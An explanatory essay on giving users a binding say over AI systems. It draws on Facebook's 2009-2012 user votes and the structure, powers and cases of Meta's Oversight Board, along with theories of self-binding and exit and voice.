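# What conflicts between social-media platforms and their users show about giving users a binding say over AI systems

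## Operators, communities and what it means for a decision to be binding

A company or public body that runs an AI system usually decides alone how the system behaves, including which topics it covers, what it refuses, what it records and when it hands a conversation over to a human. The people who use the system or are affected by it may want something different, and there is a small body of research on whether they could have a say that the organisation must honour. Most of the practical experience comes from outside AI. Social-media companies have fought with their users over rules and features for almost twenty years, and have tried user votes, an outside appeals board, volunteer moderators and fact notes that users write and rate themselves.

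### Who is involved, and what each can change

The *developer* is the company that trains an AI model. The *operator* is the organisation that runs a platform or deploys an AI system and controls its settings. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, but a bank that builds a customer-service assistant on another company's model is only an operator. *Settings* are what an operator can change in a running system: its rules, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation, the model version, and which features are switched on. The *community* is everyone who uses the system or is affected by it, whether or not they are the operator's customers.

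These parties do not have equal power over the model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's document on how its models should behave, describes a ranking in which every instruction has a level of authority and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. At the top are hard rules, most of them prohibitions, such as the one against helping a user with a bomb. Neither users nor operators (OpenAI calls them "developers") can override these rules. Below them is a larger set of defaults that can be overridden. For example, a user can set aside the default against abuse by asking for a roast. Anthropic names a similar set of parties whose wishes its model Claude has to weigh: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its programming interface, and the end users.

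So the developer sets the outer limits, the operator changes the defaults within them, and the user adjusts whatever is left, normally by asking and for one conversation. No user can change the settings for everybody else. People who are affected by the system but don't use it have no authority over it, and depend on others to consider their interests. This ranking also limits the power an operator can give its community. The operator cannot carry out a vote for something the developer's hard rules forbid, or for a model version the developer has withdrawn, even if it promised to.

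Suppose a housing association, a non-profit landlord with 4,000 homes, puts an assistant on its website to take repair reports and answer questions about rent. It chooses settings that suit its budget. The assistant suggests a do-it-yourself fix before it books a visit, explains the complaints procedure only to tenants who ask, passes any mention of money trouble to the rent-arrears team, and runs on a cheap model that handles Polish and Somali badly. None of this is sinister, but tenants might well choose a visit first, a reminder of the complaints procedure whenever a repair runs late, privacy about money unless they agree otherwise, and the better model. They would not all choose the same settings, either. A man whose neighbour has used the assistant to report him for noise also belongs to its community, even if he has never used it himself, and the two of them probably disagree about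 how it should handle noise reports.

### A case, a rule, or the body itself

Suppose the association sets up a tenants' panel. The panel might decide a *single case*, such as whether the assistant was wrong to turn away one tenant's report of damp. It might decide a *general rule*, such as whether the assistant may pass on remarks about money at all. Or it might decide *whether the panel continues to exist*, which includes setting its term and budget and deciding who can close it.

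The association gives up very different amounts of control in each. If it loses a single case, it has to make one repair visit, but losing on a rule changes thousands of conversations. Control over whether the panel continues protects its other decisions, because the association could otherwise obey every ruling it dislikes and then abolish the panel.

A useful scale for how far power has moved comes from Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, who took the idea from the autonomy levels for self-driving cars. Their scale runs from zero to five:

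- At level 0 the organisation decides alone.
- At level 1 a democratic process, such as a citizens' assembly, informs the decision. The organisation picks the question and interprets the answer as it likes.
- At level 2 the process produces a decision specific enough to carry out as written, and it takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance.
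- At level 3 the veto goes.
- At level 4 the organisation also loses control of the timing, because a condition set beforehand, such as the planned deployment of a new model, starts a binding process automatically.
- At level 5 the democratic system decides how and when such processes run, which Ovadya and colleagues call "metagovernance".

An organisation can be at different levels for different kinds of decision. Ovadya and colleagues imagine an AI company whose decisions to release a model are at level 2 while its rules for the model's behaviour are at level 4. They also allow for temporary power, such as a process whose results bind for two years. Such a process does transfer power over rules, but on its own it leaves the organisation free to decide what happens in the third year.

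### Binding and advisory

A decision is *binding* if the operator has committed, or is legally obliged, to carry it out even when it disagrees. It is *advisory* if the operator may reject it, though the operator may have to answer it in public. Level 2 is harder to classify. The default favours the community and a veto takes some effort, which could matter a good deal in practice, but the decision is still advisory because the operator can reject it.

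Level 3 also has a gap. Ovadya and colleagues exempt decisions that are technically or legally infeasible, or that fall outside the body's remit. These exemptions seem unavoidable, but they make how binding a decision is depend on who judges feasibility. Their example uses a process set up beforehand. If the operator judged feasibility itself, it could regain its veto by calling decisions infeasible.

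Seth Frey and Nathan Schneider, who study online communities, draw much the same distinction from the users' side. Their paper *Effective Voice* (2020) separates "affective" voice, which tries to move and persuade whoever holds power, from "effective" voice, which produces a binding result through a transparent process. They write that "if affective voice is the debate, effective voice is the vote". Commercial platforms give users a great deal of affective voice and very little effective voice.

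A binding say is not always better. Frey and Schneider regard the two kinds of voice as complementary and rank neither above the other. Ovadya and colleagues worry that a higher level ties the organisation to a bad decision if participants are ill-informed or unrepresentative, or if outsiders can manipulate the process. For example, eleven tenants who have their evenings free could bind 4,000 households to a rule that most of those households would hate. An advisory body with the same faults does less harm, because the organisation can reject its advice.

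### Why a promise to obey is hard to believe

The housing association could now announce that it will carry out whatever the panel decides. That announcement is easy to make, and the tenants know that the association can rewrite it.

AI developers are in the same position with the documents that govern their models. Anthropic says its constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why, is likely to change in important ways. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz would like Anthropic to promise that it will always consult Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads its work on the document, and the latest Claude Opus model about any change, and will say so publicly if it overrides either. He does not ask for anything as rigid as the American rule that three quarters of the states must ratify an amendment. His proposal would still be advisory,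 with a duty to answer, and Anthropic could withdraw it too.

Paul Gowder's *The Networked Leviathan* (2023) gives the fullest account of how a company might get out of this difficulty. Gowder, a law professor and political scientist, consulted for Facebook and helped design its Oversight Board, so he has inside knowledge and also some stake in the idea. His subject is *self-binding*, in which an operator limits its own future choices in a way that is hard to undo. He argues that companies need it because their leaders give in to short-term pressure. Enforcing a rule against a powerful person causes the company trouble now, while the benefit of consistent enforcement arrives years later. He compares the problem to smoking, which can kill even though any one cigarette does negligible damage.

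He explains the logic with a toy problem about a dictator who collects taxes. Punishing an evader costs $1,000 in soldiers and supplies, and many citizens own less than that. A poor citizen can see that the dictator would lose money by coming after him, so he doesn't pay. If the dictator had a machine that punished every evader whatever the cost, and that nobody could switch off, everybody would pay and the machine would never have to run. The dictator is also tempted to spend the same $1,000 on falsely accusing a rich citizen of evasion and seizing his fortune, but people who expect this will hide their money or flee, which leaves the dictator with less to tax. The machine solves this problem too, provided that it controls all punishment, punishes only real evaders, and has the public's trust.

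Platforms face both temptations. A company that lets off a well-connected rule-breaker invites more threats from his friends, who would gain little by threatening a company that cannot give in. And few people will spend years building an audience on a site that might delete it on a whim. Gowder admits that the analogy is loose in one respect, because a ban seldom hurts a scammer with spare accounts enough to deter him. The housing association has a similar problem. Each tip-off to the arrears team may recover some rent, but once tenants learn of the practice, they stop mentioning money trouble, and the association hears about it only when the debts are large. Over ten years, it might do better with a rule that it could not break in a bad month.

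Gowder says a commitment can both keep a company to a course of action and convince outsiders that the company will stay on it. The first has some value without the second, but a platform that depends on public trust needs both.

His first tool is an independent enforcer, someone who makes the decision but does not bear the resulting losses. An outside judge is much less sensitive to threats against the company than a founder with a fortune in its shares. His leading example is Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews the company's content decisions. Software could strengthen such an enforcer by giving it direct control over bans, for example, with an outside audit to check that the company has kept no back door.

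An enforcer's independence still depends on the company's promise to respect it. As Gowder says, the method may only push the problem back a step, since leaders who struggled to keep their own rules must now not interfere with the enforcer's money, membership and information. Size is also a problem, because a small enforcer hears too few cases to constrain the company and a large one may start to impose its own policies.

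Something else therefore has to back the enforcer. Gowder's chapter *Actually Existing Platform Self-constraint … Up to a Point* states that disobeying the enforcer must be worse for the company than obeying it, even after accounting for what angry politicians can do to a company that obeys. A court could penalize disobedience if the company has signed a contract. The public could do so by pressing for regulation or by leaving, but only if people can see the disobedience and care enough to act together. Employees could also back the enforcer, and a union might even get control over rule enforcement written into a labour contract.

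The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has objected that a board does not check a company's power if everything it does remains in the company's best interests. Gowder replies that protecting a company's long-term interests from its short-term ones is a perfectly good check. He is right about the cases his book covers, where the company and the public want the same thing in the long run. His reply is much weaker where they want different things. If tenants want the assistant to tell them whenever they could claim compensation for a late repair, the association may lose money on that rule this year and every year after. If so, the association has no long-term financial interest in binding itself to the rule, and the tenants would need a law or some way to put pressure on the association themselves.

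### Leaving and complaining

How much pressure a community can exert depends a good deal on whether it can leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert O. Hirschman described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse: *exit*, where customers stop buying or members resign, and *voice*, where they complain to the management or some other authority. Exit reduces revenue, but customers who leave rarely say what went wrong. Management can learn that from complaints, though complaining takes time and effort.

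Exit and voice affect each other, and the effect can go either way. A believable threat to leave makes a complaint more forceful, but actual departures can weaken it. In Hirschman's example of a declining state school, the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people who would have fought to improve it. Loyalty, his third term, keeps people from leaving at once and gives them a reason to complain.

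Anyone can quit an online discussion group with a click, but Frey and Schneider point out that the platform may gain from this, because the departure adds a detail to the profile it sells to advertisers. Leaving the platform itself is much harder, because it means leaving everyone who stays there. Gowder adds that quitting is the only punishment users have, and that it works badly because a large number must leave together. He therefore doubts that transparency alone can restrain a company, because users may know exactly what it did and still be unable to act on it. Users can, however, destroy a company without planning to. If one group leaves in disgust, the site becomes less useful to a second group, which then leaves too, making it less useful to a third. Users have very few options between complaining and causing a collapse, and Gowder wants companies to give them milder sanctions that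 take effect earlier.

The tenants are worse placed than most social-media users. They can telephone instead of using the assistant, if the association still takes calls, but they would have to move house to escape the assistant's settings altogether. The man in the noise report cannot even stop using it. *Leverage* is whatever a community can withhold or damage if the operator ignores it: labour, content, custom or reputation. Tenants supply no content and moderate no forum, so they can rely mainly on their ability to damage the association's reputation and on any rights the law gives them.

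### Four questions

Arrangements for giving communities a say may be called councils, boards, consultations or votes, but these names are a poor guide to how much power the communities have gained. The answers to four questions are a better guide.

1. *Who has the say?* It may be every user, a sample, a few appointed experts or whoever turns up, and people who are affected without being users may have no part in it.
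2. *Over what?* A body may decide single cases, general rules or its own survival, and its power may be binding over one of these and advisory over another.
3. *What makes it binding?* The answer could be a contract, a statute, software that the operator cannot quietly override, or the community's leverage. Sometimes it is only the operator's word.
4. *What happens when the operator disagrees?* An operator that carries out a decision it already liked has not put the arrangement to any test, so the cases to look for are those where it wanted to refuse.

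## Facebook's user votes, 2009 to 2012

Between 2009 and 2012 Facebook held three votes in which any active user could choose between its existing terms and a new version. In *A Democracy called Facebook*, Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos call these votes the first large attempt to let a social network's users decide its data policy, and they know of no other. Facebook had promised to follow the result if enough users voted, but turnout was far too low in all three votes.

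### From a backlash to a promise

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of service. The Consumerist, a consumer-affairs website, reported that the new terms gave the company control over people's photos and videos even after they deleted their accounts. According to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* (2009), Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, first defended the change. He restored the old terms after the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, threatened to complain to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator.

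On 26 February Facebook (2009) announced that users would vote on the replacement documents, and on later changes to them if enough people showed an interest. Product decisions stayed with the company, so users could vote on the terms but not on, say, a new page layout. The procedure, which Facebook wrote into the terms themselves, had four steps:

1. Facebook published a proposed change to its terms of service, called the Statement of Rights and Responsibilities, or to its privacy policy.
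2. Users could comment. The first comment period lasted about 30 days, but Facebook cut some later ones to seven or fourteen.
3. If more than 7,000 users commented on a change, Facebook had to hold a vote. Otherwise it could simply adopt the change. (The first vote went ahead without this trigger.)
4. The result bound Facebook if more than 30% of active registered users voted, "active" meaning that they had logged in during the previous 30 days. Below that quorum it was advisory.

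Facebook's privacy policy, as Silicon Republic quoted it in 2012, exempted changes made "for legal or administrative reasons" from both comments and votes. In March 2009, before anyone had voted, five computer scientists at Cambridge objected to such loopholes in *Comments on Facebook's Proposed Governance Scheme* (Bonneau, Preibusch and colleagues, 2009). They called the plan "democracy theatre", by analogy with security checks that reassure people without protecting them. They pointed out that Facebook would write the options on the ballot, decide who counted as active and choose how prominently to advertise each vote, and that it could keep proposing changes until users tired of voting. They also expected the 30% quorum to be unrealistically high.

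Facebook could also propose deleting the clause itself, like any other part of the terms, and the deletion would stand unless 30% of users voted.

### The three votes

| Vote closed | Choice | Users | Quorum | Ballots and turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2009 | New principles and terms, or the old terms | 200 million | 60 million | 665,654 (0.33%) | 74% for the new documents | Adopted the new documents |
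| 8 June 2012 | Revised terms and privacy policy, or the existing ones | Over 900 million | About 270 million | 342,632 (0.04%) | 87% for the existing documents | Adopted the revisions |
| 10 December 2012 | Further revisions, including an end to the votes, or the existing documents | Just over 1 billion | About 300 million | 668,872 (0.07%) | 88% for the existing documents | Adopted the revisions |

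Turnout in the first vote was one-ninetieth of the quorum. Ortutay (2009), in *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall*, reported that Facebook's general counsel, Ted Ullyot, called the turnout small and said the company would consider a lower threshold. Facebook adopted the documents voters had approved anyway. A spokesman told MediaPost, in *Facebook Voters Approve New TOS*, that the company planned to follow users' advice. But Robertson observes in *Mark Zuckerberg wants to democratize Facebook* that this only meant doing something the company already wanted to do.

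The second vote was prompted by Max Schrems, an Austrian law student whose group Europe v Facebook had complained to the Irish data protection regulator. After an audit, the regulator told Facebook to explain its data practices in more detail. Facebook's new draft policy also let it keep some advertising data for longer than 180 days. Schrems's group wanted much more, including a rule that Facebook must ask before using anyone's data for anything, and urged supporters to demand a vote on the group's own proposals. Out-Law News' *Facebook users may get to vote on company's data use policy* reported 47,824 comments, almost seven times the number needed to trigger a vote.

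Facebook held the vote, but users could choose only between its draft and the existing documents. Even with a turnout of 30%, the campaigners could only have kept the existing documents. Voters rejected the draft, and Facebook put it into effect within hours of the vote closing, according to Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012).

On 21 November 2012, the day before Thanksgiving, Facebook proposed to end the votes. The same proposal would also let it share data with affiliated companies such as Instagram. Of the 668,872 people who voted, 589,141 wanted to keep the existing documents and 79,731 supported the changes. In *Our Site Governance Vote*, Elliot Schrage, the company's vice-president for communications and public policy, said too few people had voted to meet the quorum and announced that the changes would take effect that day. He added that comments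 and talks with regulators had led to some clarifications, including one about sharing data with affiliates.

The written rule allowed Facebook to do this. But 3,218 more people voted in December 2012 than in April 2009, and the majority was larger, yet in 2009 the company had been willing to treat the result of such a small turnout as advice. Users had also achieved more before they had a vote. EPIC's *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012) reports that Facebook withdrew its terms in 2009 after 150,000 people joined a protest group. In 2012 almost four times as many people voted against the changes, and Facebook still ended user voting. The threat of a federal complaint, which had helped in 2009, probably mattered more than the size of the protest group or the number of opposing votes.

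Facebook continued to invite comments on new drafts for years but held no votes on them. When it next offered anyone a binding say, it was planning for outside review of its decisions and chose a board of experts.

### Why the quorum was out of reach

The 30% quorum required 300 million of Facebook's billion users to vote, roughly 450 times the number who did in December 2012. In *Facebook Isn't–and Shouldn't Be–A Democracy*, the law professor Eric Goldman first blames the quorum, which he considers at least 30 times too high. His rule of thumb is that fewer than 1% of users read any website's privacy policy, so 30% were never going to vote on one. He accepts that a threshold keeps pranksters or a small interest group from taking over the site.

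His estimate was generous to Facebook's users. All three votes would have missed even a quorum 30 times lower, or 1%. Turnout was a third of that level in the first vote and a fifteenth in the last. The December result would have been binding only with a quorum below 0.07%, which an organised minority could easily meet.

In May 2009 the law professor Anita Ramasastry warned in *The Failure of Facebook’s Voter Experiment* that the number of votes required would rise as the site grew, and urged Facebook to lower the threshold. The number rose from 60 million to 300 million, yet Schrage acknowledged in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*, his announcement of the June 2012 vote, that the process had not changed since 2009. Goldman suspects that Facebook always meant the users' power to be illusory. The figures don't show what anyone intended in 2009, when nobody had tried such a thing, but after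 the first vote Facebook knew that users had no hope of meeting the threshold, and it left the rule unchanged for three years.

Facebook blamed the rule that 7,000 comments on a proposal would trigger a vote. In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (2012), Schrage argued that the rule had "incentivized the quantity of comments over their quality". His criticism has some merit. Schrems's supporters had pasted the same sentence thousands of times. The threshold also became easier to reach as the site grew, since it required comments from only one user in 143,000 by the end of 2012, down from one in 29,000 in 2009. Even so, by Engelmann and colleagues' count, only two of the eleven proposals that needed 7,000 comments got them.

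A faulty trigger also explains only why Facebook had to hold votes, not why people didn't vote. Facebook could have raised the number of comments required to trigger a vote. It might not even have needed to, because the terms of service in force from June 2012, quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *Facebook (Un)Rocks The Vote*, counted only "substantive" comments. In Computerwoche's *User vote on Facebook privacy policies hasn't stemmed criticism*, Schrems complained that the company demanded huge numbers of comments and then criticised his group for organising them.

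### Poor notice, or little interest

Engelmann and colleagues blame much of the failure on how Facebook informed its users. They collected 5,269 comments from four dates around the last vote, between the proposal in November and the result in December. To find the topics people were discussing, they used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of comments and words by multiplying two smaller ones, one linking comments to topics and the other linking topics to words. They chose eleven topics because that number made the topics least alike.

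Some users complained that they had received no proper notice, and some found Facebook's message in a spam or "other messages" folder after voting had closed. Others wanted to move the vote to Schrems's website. A third group posted declarations, many of them copied, that forbade Facebook to use their data commercially. Many of these people wrongly believed that the company owned whatever they posted.

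The researchers also fault the procedure. Users had to comment in one place and vote in another, under deadlines that kept changing, and could only accept or reject a whole document. Only Facebook explained what the choice meant. Because the way an organisation frames a choice can affect how people vote, Engelmann and colleagues propose that outside groups offer competing explanations. Schaeffer (2012), in *Your Voice–Your Vote?*, noted that the new document in the June vote ran to 37,000 characters and came without a summary of what had changed.

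These comments come from people who eventually found the right page, so they don't show how many of the other billion users never heard of the vote. The turnout figures are a better test, because Facebook's publicity varied. In 2009 it put a notice on every user's home page and gave the vote 60 million advertising impressions. MediaPost reported that fewer than 1% of those who saw the notice voted. For the June 2012 vote Facebook claimed nearly a billion impressions, while Schaeffer wrote that only the two million or so followers of its governance page received a notification. In December it emailed more than a billion users, according to a spokesperson cited in Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*, and turnout rose from 0.04% in June to 0.07%. The emails may have caused that rise, but so might the prospect of losing the right to vote.

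Facebook also had a stronger tool for raising turnout. On the day of the 2012 presidential election, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, tested a banner at the top of American users' feeds, together with stories about friends who had voted. Users randomly assigned to get both were about 0.24 percentage points more likely to vote than users who got neither. The comparison is loose, because electing a president is very different from choosing between two privacy policies. But an extra 0.24 points would have more than quadrupled the December turnout and still left it at only about a hundredth of the quorum.

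That leaves Goldman's other explanation, that most users don't want to govern. He argues that they would rather have a "benevolent dictatorship" that guesses what they like, and that they would gain more from being able to opt out of individual features, or from real competition between sites. The low response to the 2009 notice fits his view. So does the size of a Facebook group called "Millions Against Facebook's New Layout & Terms of Service", which had 2.7 million members that April, four times the number who voted. However, joining a group takes one click, the layout was not on the ballot, and Facebook had already withdrawn the terms that people hated.

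Lack of interest is the only one of these explanations that seems large enough to account for most of the gap, but users may still have objected to Facebook deciding alone. Anyone who knew that 300 million people had to vote had a good reason not to spend an hour comparing legal documents. Goldman also notes that users rely on more motivated people to fight bad terms for them, and they may well want those people to win.

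The default mattered as much as the quorum. A proposal took effect unless 30% of users voted and most voters rejected it, so not voting helped Facebook. If a change had instead needed 30% turnout to pass, the same low turnout would have left the terms unchanged, and Facebook could not have abolished the votes.

### What the voters reveal about everyone else

Schrage stressed that less than 1% of users had taken part. The 668,872 voters selected themselves, so the vote was not a reliable measure of what users as a whole thought. A random sample of that size would have measured their opinion to within a fraction of a percentage point.

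The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out exactly how much this can matter. In his formula, which *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains, the gap between a sample's average and the true average is the product of three quantities:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here *f* is the share of the population that responds, σ measures how much opinions vary, and ρ is the correlation between holding a particular opinion and responding. Random sampling keeps ρ at zero on average. When respondents select themselves, even a small ρ can cause a large error, because a low *f* makes the middle term large.

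*Six Statistical Senses* (2022) applies this to polling on Donald Trump's vote share. Responses from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible American voters, were no more accurate than a random sample of about 400 would have been, even though the correlation between whether people responded and whether they supported Trump was only about 0.005. The size of the equivalent random sample is approximately *f* / (1 − *f*) × 1/ρ², where *f* is the share of the population that responded and ρ is that correlation. With the same correlation and Facebook's turnout of 0.066%, the 668,872 ballots would be about as accurate as a random sample of 26 users.

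Nobody knows how strongly Facebook users' opinions correlated with whether they voted, but even a small correlation could have made the result misleading. Most of the 1.01 billion users probably had no opinion, but suppose they had been evenly split. The 88% majority would then mean that about one opponent in 860 voted, compared with one supporter in 6,300, making opponents a little over seven times as likely to vote. That is quite plausible, since privacy campaigners were rallying opponents and few people had a reason to turn out to abolish their own vote.

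The result therefore shows only that the holders of at least 589,141 accounts objected strongly enough to find the ballot and use it. It does not show that most users opposed the changes, or that the 99.93% who didn't vote accepted them. Only 79,731 people voted in favour. To learn what the rest thought, Facebook would have done better to ask a thousand users chosen at random.

A high quorum reduces the risk of a misleading result. If the correlation stayed at 0.005, self-selection could shift the result by almost ten percentage points at December's turnout, but by less than half a point at 30% turnout. To reach that accuracy, Facebook would have needed about 300 million people to vote on a privacy policy.

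## How Meta's Oversight Board is built and what its rulings bind

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has promised to obey its Oversight Board, a group of outside experts, when the board orders it to restore or remove a post. The board can only make recommendations about Meta's rules for posts. Users can bring cases, but the experts decide them. Because users don't vote, the board avoids the turnout problem that defeated Facebook's user votes.

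Mark Zuckerberg suggested the Board in April 2018, when he spoke of "some sort of structure, almost like a Supreme Court", according to Lawfare's *General Documents*. The company was then in trouble over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which millions of users' personal details were shared without their consent, and over its failure to deal with hate speech during the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar. The Board picked its first cases in October 2020 and has issued decisions since January 2021.

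### The trust, the company and the members

A company owned by a trust, rather than Meta itself, contracts with the Board's members, pays them and hires the staff. Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019), the agreement Meta signed in October 2019, created the trust under Delaware law. Because the trust is irrevocable, Meta cannot take back money it has already paid in, even after a ruling it dislikes, but it can decide how much to pay next time. Tolomia (2026) reported in May that Meta had added enough to fund the Board through 2028.

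Meta also appoints the trustees, though the charter requires them to be independent (Oversight Board, 2023). There are three to six individual trustees, plus a trust company. The individual trustees also manage the company set up under the trust, and in that role they formally appoint the Board's members.

Meta picked the first co-chairs, then chose the other original members jointly with them. Since then, a committee of the Board has looked for candidates, and Meta and the public can also suggest names. The whole Board votes on each candidate, and the trustees, acting as managers, have 30 days to accept or reject the Board's choice. Members serve three-year terms, for at most nine years. The charter allows between 11 and 40 members, and the Board had 21 in December 2025.

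A member can lose the job early only for breaking the code of conduct, never for a decision about content. The bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) also require the company's individual managers to get the individual trustees' consent before removing anyone, but the same people hold both posts, so this isn't a second safeguard.

Even so, Meta has given up more control here than it did in 2009. Facebook could abolish its user votes with a proposal of its own, whereas a change to the Board's charter needs the agreement of Meta, a majority of the individual trustees and a majority of the Board. The bylaws are easier to change. After consulting the Board, Meta can rewrite the article on how people appeal if the individual managers consent, which they may not unreasonably refuse to do. Two thirds of the Board's members must agree before Meta can amend the article on its own obligations to remove one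 of the Board's existing powers. Users have no vote on any of these changes.

### From a removed post to a ruling

In 2022 the Board considered a post of a news article in which a Taliban spokesperson said that schools for women and girls would reopen. Meta had removed it because it treated the Taliban as a dangerous organisation and the post as a form of "praise" for them. Under the current bylaws, an appeal like this one goes through six steps:

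1. The user appeals to Meta. If Meta stands by its decision, the user receives a reference number and has 15 days to go to the Board. Someone who reported a post that Meta left up can appeal in the same way. Either person needs an active Facebook or Instagram account.
2. Staff sort the appeals, and a committee of members selects a few of them within 90 days. Under the Oversight Board's *Overarching Criteria for Case Selection* (2024), it looks for cases that could set a precedent, matter to public debate and affect many people, and it tries to cover different regions and languages.
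3. Five members, normally drawn at random, form a panel. At least one comes from the region that the post mainly affects. The Board keeps their names secret for their safety.
4. The panel reads the user's statement, Meta's reasons, the history of the post and comments from the public. It can ask Meta for more, but Meta may refuse, for instance on privacy grounds or because it thinks the panel doesn't reasonably need the information.
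5. The panel tries to agree and otherwise decides by majority, with no abstentions. Every member of the Board then sees the draft, and a majority of them can send the case to a new panel.
6. The Board publishes the ruling with its reasons, and Meta has seven days to carry it out.

The Board overturned the removal in the Taliban case because the post reported what the Taliban had said, and people have a right to share and receive such information, particularly in a crisis.

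The Board has two shorter procedures. If Meta admits its mistake after the committee has picked a case, the Board can issue a brief "summary" decision. If a post could cause urgent harm, the Board can rule within 30 days, but only if Meta requests or agrees to this.

Panels first ask whether Meta followed its own content policies and values. The charter also directs them to human rights norms on free expression, which the Board has made central to its work. It relies mainly on Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires any limit on speech to rest on a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. The treaty binds governments, and the Board conceded in its December 2025 five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, that applying such duties to a company "involves a degree of interpretation and imagination".

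Users wrote neither set of standards, and Meta can change its own whenever it likes. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would permit some kinds of hate speech it had banned. The announcement surprised the Board, according to Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*.

### What Meta has to obey

| Subject of the decision | Binding? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The post in the case, which the Board can restore, remove or put behind a warning screen | Yes, within seven days | Carrying out the ruling must not break the law |
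| Identical posts in a "parallel context" | Only where feasible | Meta judges whether it has the technical and operational capacity |
| Meta's rules, penalties and systems | No | Meta must answer a recommendation in public within 60 days |
| A general question on which Meta has asked for an opinion | No | Meta must answer in public within 60 days |

Meta decides whether applying a ruling to identical posts is feasible, which is the gap that Ovadya and colleagues' level 3 leaves open. For posts that are only similar, Meta promises only that the Board's decisions will inform its policies, so a user with a slightly different article about the Taliban would have to bring a new appeal. Leaving aside that nobody elected the Board, it is at roughly level 3 for single posts and level 1 for Meta's rules.

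Much of what people experience on Facebook and Instagram never reaches the Board. The charter gives it only five powers, all over content that someone has properly brought to it, and none covers how Meta ranks posts in a feed, which advertisements it sells or how it designs its products. The bylaws also exclude private messages, marketplace listings, fundraisers, dating profiles, spam, copyright disputes and everything on WhatsApp, and only Meta can shorten that list. The Board also cannot hear a case if the post is illegal in a country connected with it and allowing the post might lead a government to act against Meta. Meta decides whether this exception applies, but it must give the Board its reasons.

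The Board is free to comment on these subjects but has often said little. Platformer lists revelations from 2025 about Meta's products, including content policies that let its chatbots engage in "sensual" roleplay with children, and internal projections of $16 billion in revenue from scams and advertisements for banned goods. Meta disputes much of this. The Board did not respond publicly, and Paolo Carozza, a co-chair, told Platformer there was "a lot more room" for it to speak about such matters.

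### Half a million appeals and 65 decisions

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 558,235 appeals that year, a third more than in 2023. Users brought all but eight, which Meta referred. The Board issued 65 decisions (32 standard, 31 summary and two expedited), or about one for every 8,600 appeals.

Someone who appeals therefore has almost no chance of a ruling. Gowder's worry that a small enforcer hears too few cases to constrain a company applies here, and Carozza partly concedes the point. He told Platformer that it has "always been a little bit of a fiction" that decisions on single posts mean very much by themselves. He thinks they are useful when the Board can connect them to a wider fault in Meta's systems. On that view, their value depends on recommendations that Meta may reject.

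The annual report doesn't give the overall share of decisions overturned, but Meta had already reversed itself in all 31 summary cases, so its original decision was reversed in at least 48% of the year's 65 cases. This is very weak evidence of how often Meta gets the other half a million cases wrong, because the committee looks for important cases and Meta refers the ones it finds hardest.

The people who appeal are no more typical of users than the people who voted in 2012. A third of the appeals in 2024 came from people who gave their region as the United States and Canada, against 7% from Central and South Asia and 3% from sub-Saharan Africa. Yet the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, write in *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* that 95% of Facebook's users live outside the United States. The selection committee can correct for this by choosing more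 cases from elsewhere, which Facebook could not do with its ballots.

The Oversight Board's rulings are slow, and by the time they come, most people who were going to see the post have seen it. An early guide from the Board allowed 90 days from Facebook's final decision to the publication of the ruling. The 2025 bylaws allow 15 days to appeal and 90 to select a case, then set a target of 90 more from the day the Board announces the selection, for a total of about 195 days. Platformer found that some decisions took most of a year, even on posts that had credibly incited political violence.

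Meta appears to obey the Board's rulings on individual posts. The Board's five-year review says the company has kept its promise to do so, and Platformer, which is far more critical, mentions no refusal. The Board has an interest in saying this, but a false claim would be risky because anyone can check whether a post is back online. The charter sets no penalty for disobedience. Meta probably complies because a refusal would be public and compliance is a small burden, since users post billions of items a day and the Board rules on a few dozen a year.

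### Trump, Hun Sen and a banned account

Three cases show what happens when the dispute is about a person's whole account. The best known began on 7 January 2021, when Facebook indefinitely suspended President Donald Trump's accounts, the day after his supporters stormed the US Capitol. Facebook then referred the suspension to the Board. The Oversight Board's *Case decision 2021-001-FB-FBR* (2021), published that May, upheld the restriction but rejected the open-ended penalty, because it was not among Facebook's normal penalties, which were to remove a post, suspend an account for a fixed period or disable it permanently.

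The Board gave Facebook six months to correct this. Bond reported in *Facebook Ban On Donald Trump Will Hold, At Least For Now* that Facebook could restore the accounts, ban Trump permanently or set an end date. The ruling required Facebook to choose but did not say which option to take, and the company settled on two years. Platformer's verdict is that the Board "punted". The Board's restraint has some justification, because it applies Meta's rules and would have had to invent one to pick a length. But it did hand the most closely watched decision in its history back to the company.

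The Board did say what it wanted in the case of Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia. On 9 January 2023 his Facebook page streamed a speech in which he told opponents who accused his party of stealing votes to choose between the "legal system" and "a bat", and talked of sending gangsters to people's houses. Three users reported the video. Two of Meta's reviewers found nothing wrong with it, but its in-house experts decided it broke the rule against inciting violence and was newsworthy enough to stay up anyway. One of the users appealed, and Meta also referred the case to the Board. By the time of the ruling the video had about 600,000 views.

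On 29 June, 171 days after the speech, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended that it suspend Hun Sen's Facebook and Instagram accounts for six months. Meta took the video down. Hun Sen urged his followers to move to TikTok or Telegram, but his account was back on Facebook by mid-July.

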